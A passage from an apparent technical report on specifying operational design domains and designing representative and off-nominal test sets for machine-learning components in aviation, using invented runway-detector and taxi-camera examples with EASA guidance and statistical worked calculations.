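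But factors other than the inputs can affect whether the output is right. Two encounters may have the same five input values and need different advice because one aircraft is too heavy to climb quickly. In the take-off example, air temperature affects the right answer, but the model never receives it. A complete list of inputs therefore leaves out some operating conditions, and developers have no procedure for proving that they have thought of every condition.

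The usual reply is that the first list does not have to be complete, because developers will revise it. Kaakai and colleagues expect developers to find misplaced inputs during testing, while validating the ODD, or by analysing data from service. They then add a parameter or change a range. In its *Concept Paper*, EASA similarly asks applicants to reassess the ODD when they verify the data (DM-08), and lets them add a novelty to the ODD after analysis.

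How well this works depends on how often the missing condition occurs. Suppose the runway detector fails on a surface condition that affects one approach in 10,000. A test set of 1,000 independent approaches will miss it about 90% of the time, because $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making four approaches a day, would encounter it about every 25 days. Such gaps show up much faster in service than in testing, but by then pilots are relying on the display.

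Developers could gather the same experience earlier by running the detector on real flights without showing its output to the pilots. Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper allows for such "shadow operations", according to a blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). People or another system would still have to check the output, because a failure such as an outline slightly off the runway in snow would otherwise go unnoticed.

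Revising the ODD also affects earlier tests. If the team adds snow cover to the ODD, it must label every existing picture for snow. If some pictures in the nominal test set then become outliers, the team has to recalculate the result without them.

### Deriving the ODD from recorded data

Some developers have plenty of recordings but no good written description of the operating conditions, for instance when they are replacing an old system. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose to calculate the ODD from the recordings. Each recorded state $x_i$ becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function, known as a kernel, whose value falls from 1 towards 0 with distance:

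$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the width of the kernel along each parameter. The method then combines all $N$ kernels into one score between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two kernels have values of 0.6 and 0.5 at a point and the rest are zero, the point's score is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. A point belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold.

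The algorithm calculates kernel widths from the gaps between neighbouring records. Records in dense areas get wide kernels that cover the gaps, and isolated records get narrow ones. To set the threshold, developers hold back some of the recordings and choose an acceptable rate of wrongly excluding valid states. They can also supply states known to be outside the ODD, and the algorithm narrows the most influential kernels until those states all score below a limit.

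Christensen and colleagues tried the method on experimental vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance systems whose intended ODDs they knew, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states, respectively. More than 99% of the test points that the derived ODDs accepted were inside the intended ones. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid recorded states, the derived ODDs accepted only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. Large parts of the intended ODDs contained no recorded states.

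The kernel method does much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows or holes that encloses all the data. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical system's ODD, the hull still accepted 54.7% of test points from that region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once the algorithm had examples of points in the region to exclude. On a two-dimensional ring, the two methods overlapped the true ODD about equally well, but the hull wrongly included the hole in the middle.

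The kernel method still needs an expert. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD shows where data are plentiful, not where operation is safe. If pilots often flew unstable approaches, the ODD would include those approaches. Christensen and colleagues have not tested the effect of mislabelled records, so it is unclear how much harm a mislabelled inlier would do.

The method also cannot find a missing parameter, because it draws a boundary only in the parameters that the developers recorded. If nobody recorded snow cover, approaches with and without snow have the same coordinates. A derived ODD is a poor standard for judging the recordings that produced it. A team that never flew in rain would get an ODD without rain, and its data would appear to match that ODD. Christensen and colleagues intend the method to support expert descriptions, and it is useful in that role because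 the team can use a large difference between the derived ODD and the expert description to find where either the description or the data collection needs work.

### Other ways to draw the line

DO-178C's division between valid and invalid inputs is useful for an altimeter, where a reading of −9,999 feet is invalid. It is much less useful for a camera, because any array of pixels in the right format is valid. For example, a completely white picture taken in fog would pass the software's input checks. Most off-nominal inputs to a learned component are valid in this sense.

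EASA uses most of the same class names as Kaakai and colleagues, but defines edge and corner cases by rarity rather than by extreme values. An edge case has a rare value for one parameter, and a corner case has rare values for at least two. The two definitions often classify the same input differently. Every take-off starts at Mach 0, so Kaakai and colleagues would call the start of every take-off an edge case, but EASA would call it nominal if nothing else about it is unusual. For the runway detector, dry weather is an edge case under the extreme-value definition because "no rain" is the lower limit of precipitation. Many large runways are 45 or 60 metres wide. A width of 52 metres is rare but far from any limit, so it is an edge case only under EASA's definition.

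Rarity seems a better guide than extreme values to where a model may have had too few training examples. But testers cannot apply it until they know the distribution of each parameter, and the distribution column is mostly empty in the collision-avoidance ODD that Werner and colleagues compiled. To identify extreme values, testers need only each parameter's limits. A team could use both definitions as long as it records which one it used to place each input in the boundary set.

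Sources also disagree about which test set should hold boundary inputs. EASA includes edge and corner cases both in the tests of stability (LM-12), alongside nominal cases, and in the tests of robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13). Its examples of adverse conditions inside an ODD are snow and fog, which may be outside another component's ODD. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", which treats edge cases as a third group.

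For robustness, EASA adds two sets of test cases. One contains out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. For example, pictures from a country where the developers collected no training data may be out of distribution even though every ODD parameter is within limits. The other set contains adversarial cases, which EASA describes as not based on the requirements but able to affect the expected behaviour. EASA's glossary gives the example of an attacker projecting images onto a runway to make a landing aid report an object there. The adversarial set therefore adds to requirement-based testing, unless the team first writes a requirement about attacks. EASA asks for adversarial cases when applicants test the trained model, but does not list them for the version that runs on the aircraft (IMP-10).

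European space engineers use different terms. The glossary of ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) defines test data but has no entry for nominal or off-nominal test sets. The nearest entry is "robustness", which covers both performing the intended function with abnormal or unknown inputs and giving equivalent responses to similar inputs. Aviation engineers would call the second property stability, so a space supplier's robustness results may measure a different property from the one an aviation customer asked about.

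The automotive standard ISO 21448 classifies scenarios instead of single inputs. It sorts them into four groups by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to make known hazardous scenarios safe through design changes, and to find unknown hazardous ones by exploring. A novelty that leads to a dangerous output would be part of an unknown hazardous scenario. The standard covers foreseeable misuse and functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken, so a camera fault would fall under ISO 26262, the separate standard for faults. In aviation, however, a covered lens and an unlisted snowfall could both supply inputs for the off-nominal test set.

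### What the component should do with each class

For testing, the name of a class matters less than the response it calls for. Kaakai and colleagues analysed the possible effects of their classes on a model and its constituent, and suggested safeguards for each. With EASA's adverse and adversarial cases added, the expected responses might be as follows:

| Class | Expected response | Example |
|---|---|---|
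| Nominal | Meet the requirement | The detector reports at least 95% of runways and misleads on at most 1% of pictures. |
| Edge case or feasible corner case | Meet the requirement | The same limits apply at 3,000 metres. |
| Adverse condition inside the ODD | Degrade within limits | In moderate rain the detector may report fewer runways, but may not mislead more often. |
| Inside the constituent's ODD but outside the model's | Hand over within the constituent | A conventional formula handles take-offs below sea level. |
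| Outlier for the constituent | Reject, then hand over to the rest of the system | In heavy rain the display shows that the position is unavailable. |
| Infeasible corner case | Reject as a probable fault | The system ignores Mach 0 at 15,000 feet. |
| Inlier | Reject if an independent source disagrees | Satellite navigation contradicts the altitude. |
| Novelty | Degrade within limits if a check on the output catches it | The comparison program blanks an outline that snow has shifted. |
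| Adversarial input | Meet the requirement if the right answer is unchanged; otherwise reject | The detector ignores a pattern projected beside the runway. |

The team cannot test "degrade within limits" in adverse conditions until it sets numeric limits, for example by requiring the detector to report at least 80% of runways in moderate rain. It must also check that this lower limit is compatible with any requirement for the whole ODD. If a third of approaches took place in moderate rain and the detector reported only 80% of those runways, it could not reach 95% overall even if it reported every runway in dry weather.

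Switching to another function may also be right for some nominal inputs. A model can meet its overall requirement but be weak on particular inputs or in small regions of its ODD. Kaakai and colleagues suggest detecting those regions and switching to another function there.

A model on its own usually cannot reject an input, since a network trained to produce an outline may produce one for any picture. In the safeguards that Kaakai and colleagues describe, filters inside the constituent keep unsuitable inputs away from the model, and the surrounding subsystem detects inputs from outside the ODD. An off-nominal test of rejection therefore mostly tests the filter or detector. The requirement should name that part, because otherwise engineers may retrain a working model after a failed test.

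### Systems that accept open-ended text

All of these classes depend on a list of parameters, and nobody has such a list for free text. This gap is starting to matter in aviation. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper mentions large language models but leaves them outside its scope. According to mefby, the proposed Issue 03 includes them and would allow developers to use off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on criticality and a careful evaluation of performance. The same summary describes the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers who cannot trace an output to a requirement show instead that the system was working within its declared conditions. Developers of systems that take free text would first need a way to declare those conditions.

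The methods for describing and checking an ODD do not transfer easily to text. Christensen and colleagues represent every operating condition as a point with numerical coordinates. Stefani and colleagues require parameters that engineers can at least put in order, and leave purely categorical ones for separate treatment. A program can convert a sentence into several hundred numbers, but a reviewer could not say what limit any of them should have.

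Developers can still describe the circumstances in which people use the system. Suppose an assistant answers mechanics' questions about one aircraft type, in English, using the current maintenance manual. Language, aircraft type and manual edition are parameters a tester can check. A question about another aircraft is an outlier, and the assistant should decline it. A pasted document with hidden instructions to the assistant is an adversarial input.

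Inputs that only look nominal are harder to handle here too. If a mechanic mistypes one digit of a part number from another aircraft, and the result is a real part on this one, the question is an inlier. The assistant might give an accurate answer about the wrong part. It could repeat the part's name and ask the mechanic to confirm it, which is the same safeguard as checking a barometric altitude against satellite navigation.

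## What distribution should the nominal test set follow?

Even when testers agree on which inputs are nominal, a component's score depends on the mix they choose. The runway detector's ODD leaves out dusk and fog, so take another invented component: a camera system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about vehicles ahead. The requirement is that it miss at most 2% of them. Suppose these are its true miss rates:

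| Condition | Share of vehicles met in service | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 0.5% |
| Dusk | 15% | 2% |
| Fog | 5% | 10% |

In service, the system misses

$$0.80 \times 0.5\% + 0.15 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 1.2\%$$

of vehicles and meets the requirement. If the team tests it on equal numbers of vehicles in each condition, it will miss about 4.2% and fail.

The shares in the table are a simple operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that a component will receive in service. A test set is representative if it matches this profile, and complete if it has enough samples in every required part of the ODD, however rare. These two goals conflict when the number of samples is limited. Of 1,000 vehicles drawn at random from service, only about 50 would be in fog, and the system would miss about five of those. To get 1,000 vehicles in fog this way,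 the team would have to collect 20,000 in all.

The 2% requirement is incomplete without the mix of conditions it applies to. Aviation's numerical safety objectives limit the average probability of a failure, which is a reason to use the operational profile. But the 1.2% average under that profile includes a 10% miss rate in fog, when the crew is least likely to see the vehicle themselves. If that is unacceptable, the team should set a separate limit for fog. Weighting the conditions equally is a poor substitute, because the result depends on how the team divides them. Splitting fog into light and dense fog, each with the same 10% miss rate, would raise the equally weighted figure from 4.2% to 5.6%.

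### EASA's "uniformly"

Under objective DM-07, applicants verify their data against the data requirements. EASA's notes on that objective define representative data as sampled independently and "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" from the input space. "Uniformly" could mean that every part of the ODD should get an equal share of the samples, or that every sample should come from the same distribution, whatever its shape. Under the second reading, the samples are independent and identically distributed.

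The second reading is more likely. EASA treats representativeness as a prerequisite for estimating performance on unseen data, and such an estimate holds only for the distribution the test inputs came from. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aerospace companies, also interpret EASA as wanting performance checked on independent datasets that reflect operational conditions.

The notes on completeness are closer to the first reading. They suggest principal component analysis, which projects high-dimensional data onto the two or three directions in which they vary most. EASA expects the points to fill the resulting plot evenly. If they form a dense cluster, the team should thin it out or add data elsewhere. For the taxi camera, that could mean deleting so many daylight pictures that the dataset no longer matches the operational profile.

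Whether a test set is evenly spread also depends on which parameter testers choose. The runway detector works between 300 and 3,000 metres from the runway. If testers spread their pictures evenly over distance, half will come from beyond 1,650 metres. If they spread them evenly over the runway's apparent width, which is inversely proportional to distance, half will come from within about 545 metres. A detector that performs poorly on distant runways will do much better on the second test set.

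### What the specification should fix

The team can avoid these ambiguities by specifying the distribution before collecting any data. For the taxi camera, the specification might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Parameter ranges | Vehicles 10 to 200 metres away; visibility of at least 300 metres |
| Distribution of each parameter | 80% clear daylight, 15% dusk, 5% fog; distances as recorded on 500 taxi runs |
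| Dependencies | Share of fog set separately for each airport and month |
| Minimum counts | At least 1,000 vehicles in each condition |
| Class balance | One picture without a vehicle for every picture with one |
| Label quality | Two people agree on whether a vehicle is present; distance correct to within 5 metres |
| Sources | Real pictures from at least 20 airports; results on simulated pictures reported separately |
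| Independence | No airport appears in both the training and the test data |

The minimum counts apply to strata, which are groups of inputs that share a condition such as fog. These counts conflict with the 80/15/5 split unless the test set is very large. Reweighting, described below, resolves the conflict.

Dependencies between parameters are easy to leave out of a specified distribution. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen et al., 2024) calls a dataset representative if it covers the full range of every ODD parameter and the distribution of each parameter matches the specified one. Suppose that 20% of vehicles appear on wet pavement and 20% in low sun. A test set could match both figures whether 0% or 20% of its vehicles appear in both conditions at once. If glare from wet pavement causes most of the misses, those two test sets will give very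 different results. The paper does allow one parameter's distribution to depend on another parameter, and notes that Toulouse and Montreal have different weather.

Class balance affects some measures but not others. Adding empty pictures does not change the miss rate, which uses only pictures with a vehicle, but it can raise the share of warnings that are false. Suppose the camera also raises a false alarm on 1% of empty pictures. In a test set where half the pictures contain a vehicle, about 1% of warnings are false. In service, if only one picture in 100 contains a vehicle, about half of the warnings will be false, and crews may start to ignore them.

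### How data preparation can change the mix

A dataset that starts with the right distribution can lose it during preparation. EASA's objectives DM-01 to DM-07 follow the data from collection to verification:

| Objective | What the applicant does | How the distribution can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DM-01 | Identifies sources and collects data in line with the ODD | All the fog pictures come from one airport |
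| DM-02 | Checks the labels against the data requirements | Labellers overlook vehicles in fog |
| DM-03 | Defines the preparation steps | A step discards low-contrast pictures |
| DM-04 | Documents cleaning and other pre-processing | A program fills in missing values wrongly |
| DM-05 | Documents how it turns data into model inputs, where it does so | The new inputs leave out a condition that matters |
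| DM-06 | Divides the data into training, validation and test sets | Most of the fog pictures end up in training |
| DM-07 | Verifies the data throughout | The team checks only the original collection |

The right-hand column is not EASA's, but EASA lists several similar sources of error, including relying on a single source, faulty sampling and removing supposed outliers. Routine cleaning can also introduce errors. One of EASA's examples of cleaning is filling in a missing value with the dataset's average. If some pictures lack a visibility reading and the average is 8 kilometres, any foggy ones among them would be labelled as clear weather. Misses on those pictures would then be counted under clear daylight, where the weight is 16 times as large. EASA therefore wants a mechanism that keeps the data within requirements after every transformation.

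Developers often train a network on extra examples of rare conditions, so the training set may need a different target distribution from the test set. The specification should state both distributions.

For safety-related uses, EASA prefers real test data supplemented by synthetic data. The exception is surrogate models, which imitate a slower but trusted program and may be tested entirely on data from a high-fidelity model.

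### Sampling by stratum and reweighting

A team can meet both targets with one test set if it samples each condition separately and then weights the results by the operational profile. If stratum $h$ makes up a share $w_h$ of service, and the component misses $m_h$ of the $n_h$ vehicles tested there, the estimated overall miss rate is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h w_h \frac{m_h}{n_h}.$$

Suppose the team tests the taxi camera on 1,000 vehicles in each condition and it misses 5 in daylight, 20 at dusk and 100 in fog. The raw miss rate is 125 out of 3,000, or 4.2%. The weighted rate is

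$$0.80 \times \frac{5}{1000} + 0.15 \times \frac{20}{1000} + 0.05 \times \frac{100}{1000} = 1.2\%.$$

The equal split costs almost nothing in precision here:

| Vehicles tested (daylight / dusk / fog) | Standard error of overall miss rate | Standard error of fog miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 / 450 / 150 | 0.20 percentage points | 2.4 percentage points |
| 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.20 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |

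The second test set has fewer vehicles in daylight, which has the most weight in the overall figure, but many more in fog, where the result is most uncertain. The two effects nearly cancel out. A split of about 1,830, 680 and 490 would give the most precise overall figure, with a standard error of 0.17 points, but a team would need to know the miss rates in advance to calculate that split.

Reliability researchers have taken the same idea further. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide a classifier's input space into small cells, evaluate its robustness in each, and combine the results, weighted by the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also uses operational profiles. A test team that uses many cells has to estimate many weights, and it has no result to weight for a cell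 without data.

Reweighting can correct only for each stratum's share of the test set. If all 1,000 fog pictures come from one airport on one morning, weighting their miss rate at 5% won't make them representative of fog. The team still has to sample within each stratum as it would within the whole ODD.

### Checking numerical parameters

For parameters such as altitude or time of day, and for simple image measurements such as brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests. A Z-test can compare an average with its expected value. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares whole distributions. For every value $x$, it takes the share of the sample at or below $x$, written $F_n(x)$, and the share $F(x)$ that the specification gives. It then finds the largest gap:

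$$D = \max_x \left|F_n(x) - F(x)\right|$$

With 1,000 independent samples from the specified distribution, a gap above about 0.043 would occur 5% of the time. If the specification puts 30% of vehicles within 50 metres and the test set has 36% there, the gap is at least 0.06, so the test rejects the match at the 5% level.

For categories, the chi-square test compares the observed count $O_i$ in each category with the expected count $E_i$:

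$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Suppose the team meant a test set of 3,000 vehicles to follow the operational profile. It expected 2,400 in daylight, 450 at dusk and 150 in fog, but got 2,340, 480 and 180. The chi-squared statistic is 1.5 + 2 + 6 = 9.5. The limit for three categories at the 5% level is 5.99, so the test set fails the chi-squared test.

Yet the mismatch hardly matters, because the observed shares would raise the camera's expected miss rate only from 1.2% to 1.31%, still well below 2%. And if the team had collected only 300 vehicles in the same proportions, the statistic would have been 0.95 and the set would have passed. A larger dataset is more likely to fail over a harmless difference, and a small one may pass because it has too little data to show a difference. A more useful criterion is a tolerance on each share, based on how far it can move before the verdict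 on the requirement changes.

For a stratified test set, the team should compare the counts in each stratum with the planned counts, and then check the other parameters, such as distance, within each stratum. A chi-square test against the operational profile would flag a difference that the team intended. The set with 1,000 vehicles in each condition gives a statistic of about 6,300 because the team deliberately chose those numbers.

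The team should also choose the tests for the dataset, and their limits, in advance. EASA asks for this to avoid confirmation bias, since a team that tries several tests on a finished dataset can usually find one that the dataset passes.

### Checking images

Two sets of images can have the same distributions of brightness, distance and time of day even if one shows only yellow fuel trucks and the other only white vans. EASA accepts that checking such parameters may be too shallow for images, and gives the example of backgrounds, which nobody could list completely.

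One alternative is the distribution discriminator, which EASA takes from a report it wrote with Daedalean in 2020. This is a function $D$ that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it is in-distribution, which must be high for datasets from the target distribution and low for others. Engineers can build $D$ by any method, and they can check it without labelling any pictures because they only need to know which distribution each dataset came from.

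The discriminator has to judge the dataset as a whole. A program that scored pictures one at a time and averaged the scores would accept a test set made up entirely of clear daylight pictures, because no single picture is unusual. Engineers also need suitable out-of-distribution datasets to check the discriminator. If all of these datasets show a different kind of scene, such as motorways, engineers won't learn whether the discriminator can detect missing fog. The in-distribution examples have to come from service or another trusted source, so the discriminator cannot supply an operational profile that nobody has measured.

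EASA lists several other methods from the MLEAP project. An entropy-based analysis measures how complex the samples are, and may reveal regions so complex that the dataset probably has too few examples of them. The result depends on which data elements engineers use to calculate entropy. For data with few dimensions, a graph-based analysis shows how unevenly the samples are spread across combinations of features. A sample-by-sample similarity analysis compares two datasets, such as a training set and a test set.

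High similarity between the training and test sets needs careful interpretation, because it can occur when both match the operational profile, when both have the same gap, or when near-copies of training pictures have ended up in the test set. Citing MLEAP's results on completeness, EASA expects applicants to combine several methods case by case and usually to rely heavily on expert judgement.

### A runway dataset designed from an ODD

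Cappi and colleagues, from several French companies and research institutes, applied such data requirements to LARD, an open dataset for detecting runways during landing. They started with the geometry of an approach and set limits for six parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
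| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

These limits define a cone of positions and the allowed attitudes of the aircraft. The researchers then used the cone, the camera's properties and projection geometry to calculate where the runway can appear in an image and how large it can be. They also sorted visual features by how much a detector should depend on them. Primary features, such as the runway's four-sided shape and main markings, define the object. Secondary features, such as tyre marks, may help, but the detector must work without them. Tertiary features, such as the colour of nearby vegetation, should have no effect. A fourth group contains features that rule out a runway, such as a road's central divider.

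A program generated positions within the cone, used Google Earth Studio to render the views, and calculated the runway's corners for the labels. The team also labelled frames from landing videos on YouTube. Cappi and colleagues write that thousands of pictures of one runway would be too similar to one another, but a few dozen would contain few extreme values.

They then checked four data requirements: suitability of the source, completeness, representativeness and accuracy. For completeness, they plotted the aircraft positions and the dataset's airports. The training positions filled the whole cone, and the airports were spread around the world. For representativeness, they compared the training and test sets using plots and histograms, and found similar distributions of runway position and size. The comparison also revealed some weaknesses. Runways in the real pictures tended towards the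 bottom right, apparently because of the cameras' position in the cockpit, and few pictures showed a runway close up.

This procedure is a good way to design for completeness. It has a large gap as a check on representativeness, because Cappi and colleagues assume that the test set is representative of the ODD and then measure the training set against it. They leave comparing synthetic images with those a camera would take in service to future work.

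Random positions across the cone are also unlikely to match real approaches. At 3 nautical miles, the lateral limit of 4° is about 390 metres from the centreline, and few airliners on a stable approach are that far off. If the detector makes most of its mistakes there, its average score will understate its performance in service. Cappi and colleagues suggest adding operational scenarios drawn from recorded traffic, and the same recordings could provide weights for positions in the cone.

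The data also changed the ODD. The first version of the generator could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the team limited the ODD to clear daylight. A later version uses Microsoft Flight Simulator and removes the need for this limit. The change was legitimate because the team passed it back to the system's ODD, but it affects how to read a score. If developers removed fog from the taxi camera's ODD, the expected miss rate would fall from 1.2% to about 0.7% with no change to the model, but the aircraft would still meet 5% of vehicles in fog. The road-vehicle standard ISO 34503, as Cappi and colleagues describe it, separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions that the system may encounter. A test report should state what share of the target operational domain the ODD excludes.

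### Foreseeable conditions without frequencies

The US FAA has sponsored research on a different kind of safety argument. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) uses three "overarching properties": the requirements capture what people want, the product meets the requirements, and nothing else in the product does unacceptable harm. The second property applies under foreseeable operating conditions, which include all known normal and abnormal conditions. The argument for it therefore depends on the data used to qualify the component being an adequate proxy for those conditions.

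This premise covers which conditions occur but not how often. In the report, "operational profiles" refers to laboratory runs that charge, discharge and measure batteries. A reviewer could accept either mix of the taxi camera's test data as a proxy for the foreseeable conditions, but one mix would give a pass and the other a fail. Paul and colleagues also concede that the premise may be impossible to guarantee when the operating conditions involve continuous parameters.

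The researchers' own example is a backup power supply for a flight recorder, in which two neural networks estimate the battery's long-term health and remaining charge. The data came from a NASA laboratory that ran four lithium-ion batteries through repeated cycles until they had lost 30% of their capacity. Some of the discharges went below the manufacturer's recommended voltage to age the batteries faster. The researchers treated the laboratory discharges as equivalent to those in service. But a backup battery presumably spends most of its life charged and idle, so records from aircraft might show a very different distribution of ages, temperatures and discharge depths.

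*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up report, is stricter about data. It requires both the development data and the qualification data to be "statistically related" to the foreseeable operating conditions. The two datasets will then also be related to each other, but the teams must keep them logically separate and never share them. Two fair samples from the same operational profile should look alike, so their resemblance is not a sign of leakage. The report adds that sharing would do no harm if the qualification data captured the operating conditions completely, which isn't possible for continuous conditions.

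They also want customers, safety engineers, system engineers, AI engineers and regulators to agree on the operating conditions. But "statistically related" does not specify how close the relation must be. If the agreement included weights and tolerances, testers could check the test set against them.

### When the profile is unknown or changes

A new product has no service history, but for some parameters a team can use other records. Airports keep years of weather observations, for example, so the team can estimate how often fog occurs before any aircraft carries the camera. The number of vehicles with broken lights is harder to estimate. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an iterative approach in which engineers collect some initial data, study how the data vary, and combine this with an analysis of the operational domain that starts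 from existing knowledge.

The team can also find out how much the uncertainty matters. If dusk stays at 15% and fog replaces clear daylight, the taxi camera's miss rate in percent is

$$0.725 + 9.5f,$$

where $f$ is the share of vehicles met in fog. It reaches 2% when $f$ is about 13.4%. If every plausible estimate of fog is between 3% and 8%, the team does not need a better one. If some estimates reach 15%, it should either collect more weather data or improve the detector in fog.

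A stricter approach is to apply the 2% limit to each condition separately. A component that meets it in every condition will meet it for any mix of them, so the team doesn't need a profile. But the taxi camera would fail because of fog, and this approach may rule out components that would be safe on average.

Profiles also change after deployment. At a fog-prone airport, 20% of the vehicles met in December might be in fog, which would raise that month's miss rate to about 2.6%. The requirement therefore has to state the period and fleet it covers. EASA's data requirements include timeliness, meaning confidence that the data apply to the period of intended use.

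When only the mix changes, the team can update the weights and recalculate the result without running any new tests. Aircraft could log the visibility and time of day during taxiing for this purpose, without anyone labeling images. The log should not count only the vehicles that the camera detected. In the example, leaving out the missed ones would make fog appear to account for 4.6% of vehicles instead of 5%, and the error would be larger for a condition in which the camera missed more.

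Reweighting the strata does not help when the inputs within a stratum change. If airports replace their tall trucks with low electric tugs, the camera may start missing more vehicles even in clear daylight, and the old daylight result will no longer apply. The team then needs to collect and label new pictures. The JARVIS project's *JARVIS D 5.4 Whitepaper on Dataset Creation* (2026) treats long-term maintenance as part of a dataset's life cycle, along with collection and analysis.

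## How should an off-nominal test set be built when its inputs are rare or unbounded?

A team can use the operational profile to decide how much fog to include in a nominal test set, but the profile is little help with a rare input such as an insect on the lens. If this happens on one approach in 10,000, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each making four approaches a day, would need about four years to record 59 cases. That is the fewest that can show, with 95% confidence, that a component fails on less than 5% of such cases. The shortage worsens as scenarios involve more interacting conditions, because safety-critical events then make up a rapidly shrinking share of the data. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) calls this pattern the "curse of rarity", a term from research on automated driving.

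Inputs from outside the ODD have no natural distribution. If testers drew every pixel at random, nearly all the images would look like static, and a detector that was useless in heavy rain might still reject a million of them in a row. Under objective LM-13, EASA asks for out-of-distribution test cases but doesn't specify how many, or from what distribution. The best basis for choosing both is hazard analysis, in which safety engineers work out how a component's failures could lead to harm and how bad the harm would be.

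In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) start from such an analysis for a runway detector on an autonomous cargo aircraft. They rate an undetected runway as a major failure, which puts the detector at level C and limits its failures to 1 in 10,000 approaches. Engineers can use the same kind of analysis to rank causes. A cause deserves more tests if it could produce a dangerous output that nothing else on the aircraft would catch.

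### Causes, severity levels and responses

For the invented runway detector, the dangerous output is a misleading outline that gets past the comparison program. The engineers work back from it to whatever could produce one. Part of their list might look like this:

| Cause | Severity levels | Expected response | Pass criterion at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault: dead rows of pixels | 1, 20 and 200 rows | Correct outline or "no runway" | No misleading outline in 299 tests |
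| Degraded image: water on the lens | 5%, 25% and 75% of the view | Correct outline at 5%, "no runway" at 75%, either at 25% | No wrong response in 59 tests |
| Excursion beyond the ODD: heavy rain | 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour | Correct outline or "no runway" | No misleading outline in 299 tests |
| Data error: picture delivered late | 0.1, 0.5 and 2 seconds | Reject if over 0.2 seconds late | Correct in every test, including just below and above the limit |
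| Hostile input: false runway projected on the ground | 5, 20 and 45 metres wide | Outline the real runway or report "no runway" | False runway never outlined in 59 tests |

Each severity level needs a measurable unit, or two laboratories may test different things under the same name. The lowest level should be just past normal conditions, and the highest should be severe enough that the right response is obvious.

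Late pictures need only a few tests because the check compares two clock readings in ordinary code that a reviewer can read. The other causes in the table need statistical testing.

Some causes also affect which oracle the test needs. If a knock turns the camera by 0.3 degrees, the network may outline the runway perfectly in the picture, while the outline on the pilots' display is off by more than the quarter-degree tolerance. Comparing the network's outline with a label drawn on the picture would miss this error, so the testers need the runway's true position relative to the aircraft.

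### Combinations

Testers also have to decide which causes to combine, because water on the lens may be harmless by day but blinding in low sun. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for car cameras based on situation coverage, which divides the circumstances a system may face into a grid so that engineers can see which cells they have dealt with.

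The method has three stages. First, experts take an existing list of thirty "noise factors" that degrade car cameras, drop those that only slow or interrupt the stream of pictures, and give each remaining factor two or three states. A lens scratch, for instance, is absent, low or high. They also record which factors tend to occur together. Second, they list the combinations of states within each of five groups and remove the infeasible ones:

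| Group | Example | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between units | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Electromagnetic interference | 24 |

Third, they attach each combination to a performance requirement. In the paper's example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must correctly locate pedestrians on or near the crossing under all the conditions in a given row of the grid. This is a good way to write an off-nominal requirement because the text includes the conditions, so a tester can look them up.

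The grids are a less convincing way to choose which conditions to test together. They contain only 252 combinations in total because Shahbeigi and colleagues build each group's grid separately. A scratched lens and low light are in different groups, so no row contains both, although a scratch probably does the most harm at night, when it scatters light from oncoming headlamps. Multiplying the five grids together would give about 80 million combinations. Removing infeasible combinations hardly helps because it shrinks only the usage grid, from 144 rows to 108.

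A compromise is to test each degraded state alone and then in pairs. The paper's table of 22 factors gives 30 single-state cells and at most 427 pairs. Testers can then use hazard analysis to add the few triples that look dangerous.

The definition of severity is another weakness. A scratch is "low" if the AI can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs object detection, so testers would have to know how the component performs before they could assign a picture to a cell. Defining severity by the scratch's width, or by the share of the view it blurs, would avoid this.

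The work is a position paper with no experiments, and its expert judgements are illustrations. The list of factors leaves out corner cases such as reflections that create ghost objects. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) found little empirical evidence on whether grids of this kind reveal more faults than other ways of choosing tests.

### How many tests per cell

If a component must fail on less than a share $r$ of the inputs in a cell, and the team will accept no failures, it needs $n$ independent tests such that

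$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05$$

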